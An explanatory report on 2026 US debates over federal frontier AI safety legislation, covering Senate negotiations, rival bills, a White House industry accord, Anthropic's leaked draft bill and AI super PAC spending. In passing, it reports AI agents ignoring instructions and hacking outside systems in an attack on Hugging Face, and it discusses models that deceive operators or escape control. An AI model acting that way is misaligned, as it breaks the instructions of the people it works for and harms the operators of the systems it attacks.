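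The bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Cruz had planned a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. He canceled it to concentrate on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

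By September, AI agents had ignored instructions and hacked outside systems, most famously at Hugging Face. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, and others who had left leading companies were warning the public about AI. On September 12, technology leaders called for more government oversight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk have all made such calls, and Amodei has pressed hardest for slower development. Thune spoke with Klobuchar that night about a "path forward", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

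### What the senators were trading

Most of what is known about the terms comes from Senate aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care", which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

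Such a duty could require more of developers than the state frontier laws do. A company that follows its own minimal safety framework can comply with California's law, but its precautions could still fail a reasonableness test.

The strength of the duty would have depended on who could enforce it, which is unclear from the reports. If only the Secretary could, an administration that opposes AI regulation could have left it unenforced. Allowing injured people to sue would have given companies much more to fear, and some Republicans would probably have objected.

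The government would also have gained a role in testing models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models", but the senators had not agreed on who would run the tests. That choice affects what a test can find. Officials with security clearances know more than a private laboratory about building a nuclear weapon, while outside researchers may have more practice at catching a model that deceives its operators.

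Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company to be able to challenge that decision in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government would have. That power would depend heavily on who had to go to court first. Suppose officials concluded, two days before a model's release, that it could help someone make a pathogen. If they could order a halt, the model would stay unreleased while the company sued. If they had to persuade a judge first, they would have only two days to do it, and a developer that published the model's weights could not take them back. Under the House bill introduced in July, the Secretary could suspend a model by temporary order without going to court first.

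In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on "certain risks posed by AI models". One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Because the restriction applied to enforcement, it would clearly have covered existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, whereas the word "new" in the House bill left that in doubt.

The senators never published the list of risks, which would have determined how much of those laws survived. Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the list covered only those threats, California could still have required developers to explain how they keep a model from escaping human control, but not how they keep it from helping to build a biological or nuclear weapon. The federal duties might have been just as narrow. If so, they would not have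 covered incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which had made the bill urgent but involved neither biology nor nuclear material.

### Cantwell's objections

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not one of the negotiators, although she had given them her views. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell had posted about the dispute on X.

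She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or help develop biological and nuclear weapons. She also opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. That condition left room for a deal, but only if Cruz accepted stronger duties than he seemed to want in exchange for preemption, the part of the bill he cared about most.

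Cantwell set out her alternative on October 7. Under her plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write enforceable safety standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three state frontier laws requires an independent audit before release. The NIST standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and agents that escape testing environments.

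The plan has six principles and no legislative text. An aide told Roll Call that the penalties would emerge in later discussions (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The plan is still a marked change from earlier in the year, when Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Indiana Republican Todd Young directing NIST's AI center to develop voluntary testing standards.

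Critics of state regulation saw a gap on preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute". This fairly describes what companies would want in exchange for audits before release, but it is less convincing about consumers, who would gain from a federal audit whether or not Illinois also required one.

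### Why the talks stalled

Trump gave Republicans little reason to compromise. In a September 14 post, he claimed that existing criminal and regulatory powers were enough and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies "can self-police". Any bill would have had to pass the House and then go to Trump for his signature.

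Senate Republicans were not pushing hard for legislation. John Barrasso, their second-ranking leader, doubted that any proposal was close to a vote. Thune called the bill the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". At their party lunch on September 15, at the height of the public alarm, Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth, according to several senators.

Limited time made agreement harder. In mid-September, the House planned to be in session for only one more week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for three. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

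According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their rival bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to offer another, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

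On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The Senate ran out of time to pass a bill, but the disagreement over the strictness of the federal rules better explains why the negotiators did not even introduce one. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, Thune needed at least seven Democrats to end debate, and Klobuchar was unlikely to bring that many while Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was objecting in public. Cantwell also had an incentive to wait, since a Democratic victory would put her in line to chair the committee.

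### The AI Safety Board bill

On the day the talks stalled, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release.

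Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline is twice as long as California's and ten times as long as New York's and Illinois's. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". On incident reporting, a state law would often have protected the public better.

Warner tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", which suggests that Warner's bill left those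 laws in place.

Cruz added that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". His concern about haste was reasonable, since no committee had examined Warner's text, but his own bill was still secret, which weakened his complaint about closed lawmaking. His objection also does not show how many senators would have supported Warner in an ordinary vote. Warner probably expected to lose and wanted to put Republicans on record before the election. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked during the debate whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves.

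### The accord and the June order

Trump responded the same day by signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with technology executives after a lunch at the White House. He published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The six companies that joined were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

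The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators would assess them, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the company's controls. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why the public should trust executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

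The signatories wrote that it might eventually be sensible to turn their commitments into binding rules, according to Roll Call. Thom Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the 2025 moratorium, likewise favored having the industry devise rules that Congress could later make law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

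The accord was Trump's second voluntary scheme of the year, after an executive order in early June that invited developers to share certain models with the government before release. Federal officials examine the models under the order, while developers and evaluators from outside government examine them under the accord. No law requires developers to take part in either.

The public also knows little about what officials do with the models they see. In early October, Democrats were still pressing the White House about an AI framework it had kept secret (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Hawley said in September that the administration was doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted to "firm it up". Trahan argued for placing AI safety in the Commerce Department because, she said, the public could see it there.

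| | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's talks | Warner's bill | Cantwell's framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Meet the board's standards and have a safety plan | Meet NIST's standards | Keep its own promises |
| Who examines models | Unsettled | AI Safety Board | Government and independent experts | Company and outside evaluators |
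| Control over release | Government could block; company could go to court | Board has access for 45 days beforehand | No release before an independent audit | Company decides |
| State laws | States could not enforce laws on certain risks | Apparently left in force | No preemption if the federal standard is weak | Left in force |

Neither of Trump's schemes can displace a state law, because neither is a statute or a regulation. Illinois is also unlikely to accept the accord in place of its own audit, since the accord does not legally require an audit.

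The accord also weakens the political case for preemption. Supporters usually argue that one national rule should replace many state ones, but the accord is only a promise. If Congress blocked the state frontier laws and relied on the accord, a developer that skipped its outside evaluation would face no penalty under those laws. The result would be close to the 2025 moratorium.

Supporters could reply that the state laws are redundant if the leading companies already do most of what they require. But in that case the laws also place little burden on those companies, and they matter most if a company stops keeping its promises. State law can even make some of the accord's promises enforceable, because a company that copied them into the safety framework it publishes in California would be legally bound by them. Duball also describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack,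 whose plaintiffs cite California's frontier law to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense.

### The Senate after the election

Schatz had said Congress should take up AI in the lame-duck session if no catastrophe forced it to return sooner. Cruz had postponed a markup until then, but by early December there was no sign of it. Bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, and members had turned to planning for the new Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bernie Sanders wanted measures including a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which went much further than any of the September proposals.

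Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has asked for a select committee to handle AI in one place. Such a committee is needed because senators have proposed giving responsibility for AI safety to both the Commerce and Energy departments, which answer to different committees.

But a select committee could delay legislation. The Senate would first have to settle its members and powers, and such committees often have the power to investigate a subject but not to send a bill to the floor. It would also compete with the Commerce Committee just as Cantwell prepares to lead Commerce with a framework already written. A new committee would not change the vote count either. From January, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on a frontier bill, and Cruz has already said that his support depends on a federal standard that also deals with the state laws.

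## Anthropic's leaked draft bill and the divisions among AI companies

On October 16, 2026, two and a half weeks after the Senate talks stalled, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and shown to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Anthropic had publicly supported the California and Illinois laws. Within days the company promised to revise the draft, and in December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a federal floor. Most of the other large AI companies prefer a ceiling and have said much less about what duties it should contain.

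### What the draft would have done

The draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same figures at a much earlier stage, to determine which risks a company must plan for.

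The Commerce Department would have had to make a detailed case to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., rather than issue the order itself. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explained that the judge would have owed no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

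Outside evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and examined the companies and their models periodically. A developer could have paid its own evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have had 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the department would have had no power to set standards for them.

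Anthropic's draft would have explicitly displaced state rules on the public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and the reporting of critical incidents, which make up most of the three frontier laws. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. In these respects it resembled the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July. Unlike that bill, it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

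Hashim criticized the draft but thought parts of it were better than the House bill, including its provisions on how companies secure their models and on models that escape containment or automate AI research.

### The objections and Anthropic's answers

Safety advocates attacked the draft at once. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His criticism is fair if the draft is compared with the House bill, which would license its verifiers. It is weaker if the comparison is with Illinois, which does not license auditors either, though it sets rules on their independence and experience.

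The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. It would have preempted the state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

The risk threshold of widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage also looked outdated. None of the summer's reported incidents with AI agents appears to have reached it, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not have met it.

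Over the summer, the administration imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". That experience would naturally make the company fear an unchecked government and want a judge involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that since officials can already halt a model in practice, Congress should give them a formal way to halt it first and let the company go to court afterward.

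Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He defended common federal rules on disclosure and incident reporting but conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The revised text would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

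Cimino was less convincing on blocking models. He said the new procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, yet the draft barred any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. His statement is consistent with the draft only if an export control that forces a company to switch off a model doesn't count as a suspension.

Amodei gave a fuller account on December 7 in a reply to a critic, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to turn its policy framework into legislative language. He wrote that his team should not have made the result look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He took responsibility but said he had not read the text, because it was a quick exercise and not a serious push to pass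 a law.

That is hard to reconcile with the company's statements in October, when its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and described the text as a bill that represented Anthropic's proposals. Amodei may well have known little about the wording, but congressional staff who received the text had good reason to read it as what Anthropic wanted, or at least would accept.

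His position on state law has changed in substance. He wrote that federal rules should mainly be a floor and that Anthropic would support bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they fit five principles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had set out these principles a week earlier: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing" the most advanced models. Trahan had already proposed a floor on November 19, so Anthropic was moving toward the Democrats who will soon run the House. The word "mainly" leaves Anthropic free to accept some preemption later.

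### Anthropic's record since 2024

Amodei says his approach came from his experience with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and all of them hated it. So he drafted alternative versions, wrote much of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this nearly worked. He also says an investor he does not name made "mafia-style" threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

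In June 2025 Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in a New York Times essay and asked Congress for transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He accepted that a federal transparency standard, once in place, could supersede state laws, and did not defend state authority for its own sake. The October draft was therefore less of a reversal than its critics suggested, because Anthropic had long been willing to trade state rules for federal ones and the argument was over the terms.

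Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. Amodei says the company had earlier prepared a stronger version, but that the sponsors had to compromise to keep a second large company at least neutral. He also says the law's passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. In mid-2026 Anthropic expanded its framework beyond transparency to include mandatory testing and a power to block releases.

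His account is coherent, and the veto of SB 1047 supports his reading of California politics. But the account fits Washington in October 2026 less well, because a bipartisan House bill with stronger duties already existed when Anthropic offered Congress a weaker one.

### OpenAI and matching state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. It offered little in return, only voluntary cooperation between companies and the government. By August it was more flexible toward the states. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote the letter asking Newsom to accept European or federal commitments in place of state rules.

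Lehane welcomed New York's decision in December 2025 to align its frontier law with California's, but repeated that a single federal standard would be better. OpenAI's testimony for the Illinois bill in April 2026 followed the same reasoning. The strategy is practical because, if states copy one another, OpenAI gets something close to a national rule without relying on Congress, where a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

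States do not copy each other's laws exactly, which weakens this approach. OpenAI supported the Illinois law even though it added an annual audit, which suggests that the company can accept increasingly strict rules as long as they do not conflict with each other. Its public support for state laws is also in tension with the political spending of its president, Greg Brockman, a large donor to a super PAC that opposes strict state rules.

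### The other companies and Andreessen Horowitz

Google told the White House in March 2025 that Congress should preempt state laws on frontier AI. Microsoft and Meta went further that summer by making the moratorium a top priority. Yet after Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law, Meta called it a positive step. The law was by then certain to take effect, so Meta risked little by praising it.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and benefits when they build faster. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that federal regulation was wiser.

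xAI is the least consistent. Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in August 2024, and in September 2026 he joined the calls for more oversight. But his company has sued over state laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. None of those laws deals with catastrophic risk, so Musk could say he wants strict rules on dangerous models and few on anything else. The California suit concerns a law requiring disclosure from developers, however, and disclosure is also the main tool of the frontier laws.

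The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI startups, fought SB 1047. During 2025 it argued that Congress should govern how companies develop models while states police harmful uses. The June 2026 House draft divided authority similarly but included far heavier federal duties than the firm had asked for. According to the Washington Examiner, industry groups joined unions and civil society groups in opposing the draft. Companies could evidently support a federal limit on state regulation in principle and still oppose a specific proposal.

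| Company | What it would accept | Date of position | Where its conduct differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal floor with strict duties | December 2026 | Its own draft, circulated until October 2026, set a ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| OpenAI | State laws that match one another; prefers a federal standard | April 2026 | Its president funds opponents of strict state rules |
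| Google | A federal ceiling on frontier rules | March 2025 | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; promised outside evaluation in the September 2026 accord |
| Microsoft | No state rules, judging by its lobbying | July 2025 | Did not join the September 2026 accord |
| Meta | No state rules, judging by its lobbying | July 2025 | Praised SB 53 in September 2025 |
| Nvidia | A federal ceiling, with no duties specified | December 2025 | Joined the September 2026 accord |
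| xAI | More oversight of frontier models, by an unspecified government | September 2026 | Has sued over three states' AI laws since late 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal ceiling on development, with state rules on harmful uses | 2025 | The June 2026 House draft drew a similar line, but industry groups opposed it |

Several of these entries are more than a year old and predate the Hugging Face attack. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September 2026. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early December OpenAI also wanted to pace development. A company that wants slower development can still want only one government to enforce it.

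### How well the patchwork argument holds up

The industry's case begins with the fact that developers train one model for the whole country, in runs costing millions of dollars or more, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The article argues that this distinguishes AI from the pork at issue in a 2023 case, in which the Supreme Court let California regulate how farmers raise pigs whose meat is sold in the state.

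Another Lawfare article cites SB 1047 as an example of one state dictating AI development for the whole country. The example is a good one because the bill would have let the state punish a company for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but Newsom vetoed it. The three frontier laws that followed leave training and release decisions to the company, so the training argument is much stronger against possible future state laws than against those already enacted.

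The usual evidence for a patchwork of state laws is the number of bills introduced. Longe and Barkley (2025) cited more than 1,000 AI bills from lawmakers in 45 states that year, and lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 in 2026. Three frontier laws came out of those two years, roughly one for every 800 bills. California's rules on training data and watermarks also bind developers, but the total remains small with them included. A large share of the bills concern other subjects, such as algorithmic discrimination, on which dozens of states proposed measures.

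Bill counts have some value, because companies pay people to follow bills and lobby on them, and a legislature can move quickly after an accident. The patchwork of state laws is best understood as a reasonable forecast. Anthropic's work in five more states suggests that further frontier laws are coming, and in October Hashim considered stronger ones imminent.

Cost estimates are scarcer than bill counts, and one often cited in debates over preemption concerns privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, estimated that a 50-state patchwork of privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. This is a poor comparison for frontier AI laws, though the funding does not make the number wrong. The study assumed that every state would pass a privacy law, and such laws reach many ordinary businesses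 that hold customer data, while frontier laws reach a handful of developers in three states.

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold might employ ten people at $300,000 each solely to comply with the three state laws, and pay $2 million for the Illinois audit. Compliance would then cost $5 million a year, or 1 percent of its revenue. The share would be far smaller for OpenAI or Google. A demanding audit could cost several times as much without becoming a serious obstacle for companies of that size.

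Small firms come up often in the debate, but the frontier laws mostly don't apply to them. A startup with 20 employees is much more likely to worry about state rules on hiring software or chatbots. The House bills would have left most of those rules in place, and Anthropic's draft would leave at least the ones concerning children. Preemption limited to frontier AI would therefore give small firms little relief. They could gain indirectly if it lowered the price of the models they buy, but compliance costs of 1 percent or less would barely affect that price.

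The last part of the case is competition with China. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer wrote that "this growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could undermine American innovation. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* quotes and disputes this passage, arguing that they exaggerate the drawbacks of regulation and play down the drawbacks of having none. Neither side measures these drawbacks. Current laws must have only a small effect on speed, since a company can release a model without waiting for any state's approval.

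The argument also became harder for the companies to make in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Musk all agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Executives who favor slower development can hardly argue that a 72-hour reporting deadline would lose the race. They can fairly argue that an agreed slowdown that includes China is safer than one that a single state imposes on American companies alone.

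Frazier told a House committee in 2025 that frontier models are a federal matter because of the national security stakes. That is a better argument for passing a federal law than for blocking state regulation before one exists.

### Whether companies back rules that burden their rivals

People on nearly every side of this dispute have accused someone of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. A leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. David Sacks had made almost the same accusation against Anthropic by name a month earlier.

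The state laws are poorly suited to protecting Anthropic from new competitors, because they put the heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic and exempt a startup until it earns $500 million a year. A company trying to shut out newcomers would want a rule that burdened them, such as a costly license that every developer needed before training its first model.

Rivalry among the largest companies is a better reason for suspicion. Rules modeled on what Anthropic already does would cost it less than they would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Pacing, which Trent described as functioning "like a moat", could help Anthropic even more, because if all developers slow down equally, the leader will probably stay ahead. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow everyone down, and that it had had two profitable quarters and was heading for a stock market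 listing.

Amodei replies that he read the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047. He accepts that capture happens in some industries but thinks critics have applied the idea to AI regulation without good reason. He also says that running a frontier company teaches things outsiders miss. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless because it never has to justify its decisions. An agency that must persuade a court will prepare its cases properly, so a court requirement that sounds lenient may turn out to be strict.

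He may be right about how agencies behave over many routine decisions, but the delay matters more in an emergency. The October draft also favored the developer at the hearing by directing the judge to consider the harms of blocking a model. The leaked text is better evidence that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government than that it was trying to burden its rivals, since the high bar for a federal order and the relief from state law would have applied equally to every frontier developer.

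The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned instead that federal preemption could entrench the industry's power by weakening the states. It recommended a strong federal floor with bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. The warning fits the 2025 moratorium, under which Microsoft and Meta would have escaped state rules without accepting federal ones, better than the July House bill, which it fits poorly because the largest companies would have accepted duties heavier than any state's in exchange for relief from state law.

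Distrust of Anthropic went beyond its draft bill. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

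Those accusations concern how Anthropic builds models and do not show that its legislative proposals are bad, but they do affect how useful its support is to a bill's sponsor. Anthropic's backing had probably helped win Republican votes in Illinois. In Washington, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside the company for Amodei's latest proposals, and the safety groups that might have welcomed them had spent the autumn fighting his draft.

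## Super PAC spending and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, AI investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The group's press release promised $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda", as quoted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). A rival network, Public First, formed within months. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

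The Leading the Future and Public First networks both accept some regulation, including protections for children online, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. They differ most on state authority. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules. When Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's parent nonprofit in February 2026, it said the nonprofit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026).

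### Who paid for Leading the Future

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them as individuals, not on behalf of OpenAI. These donations make up $75 million of the $80.8 million in receipts listed by Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that draws on Federal Election Commission filings.

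The network spends on Democratic races through Think Big and on Republican races through American Mission. A third committee, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October for candidates who support data centers.

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its federal filing for the period showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The network's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an Intercept investigation which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

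The founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and share a strategist with it. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and claimed credit when he lost. The method is to attack a few opponents hard enough that others take note, and to support friendly candidates in both parties.

### Meta's committees in the states

Meta created its own committees and directed much of their money at state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, lists Forge the Future for state races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for those in Illinois. By late June the company's committees had spent only $1.9 million. Two others, one of them for California, held $65 million and had spent none of it.

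Spending on state races gives a company another way to avoid strict state laws. If a legislature never passes such laws, the company has less need for Congress to override them. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that, by August, super PACs on both sides were putting money into state elections. Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, where Ron DeSantis had been fighting his own party over AI rules.

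### Public First and Anthropic's gift

Public First has a Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values, led respectively by former members of Congress Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart of Utah. The parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

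It is only partly right to call the network Anthropic's super PAC, as news reports often do. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's gift to influence elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The gift could still indirectly support election spending by paying for public education that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from unrestricted donations. Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million to the super PACs themselves, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

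| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts disclosed by the super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
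| Date of the count | Early December 2026 | October 22, 2026 |

Public First's figures omit the last two weeks of the campaign. Spending in those figures far exceeds receipts, so the public still cannot see who paid for much of it. Later filings may explain part of the gap.

Public First appears to favor Democrats mainly because it spent $13.2 million on one Democratic primary. In other races, it had spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, including about $1 million for Celeste Maloy of Utah, a House sponsor of the SAFE AI Act outline.

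### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to succeed Jerrold Nadler in a wealthy Manhattan district, and that November Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not close to being the front-runner at the time and that the attack helped him. Bores, who was little known, could now tell Democratic voters that Silicon Valley billionaires were trying to stop him.

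Leading the Future eventually spent about $8.2 million on ads and other efforts against Bores. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.3 million supporting him, according to Ainauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. That total includes $13.2 million from Public First, so about $6 million must have come from other committees. Bores made AI regulation central to his campaign. By late May, a poll showed him level with Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman.

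Lasher won the primary on June 23 by 39.1 percent to 35.0 percent, in the Associated Press's latest count.

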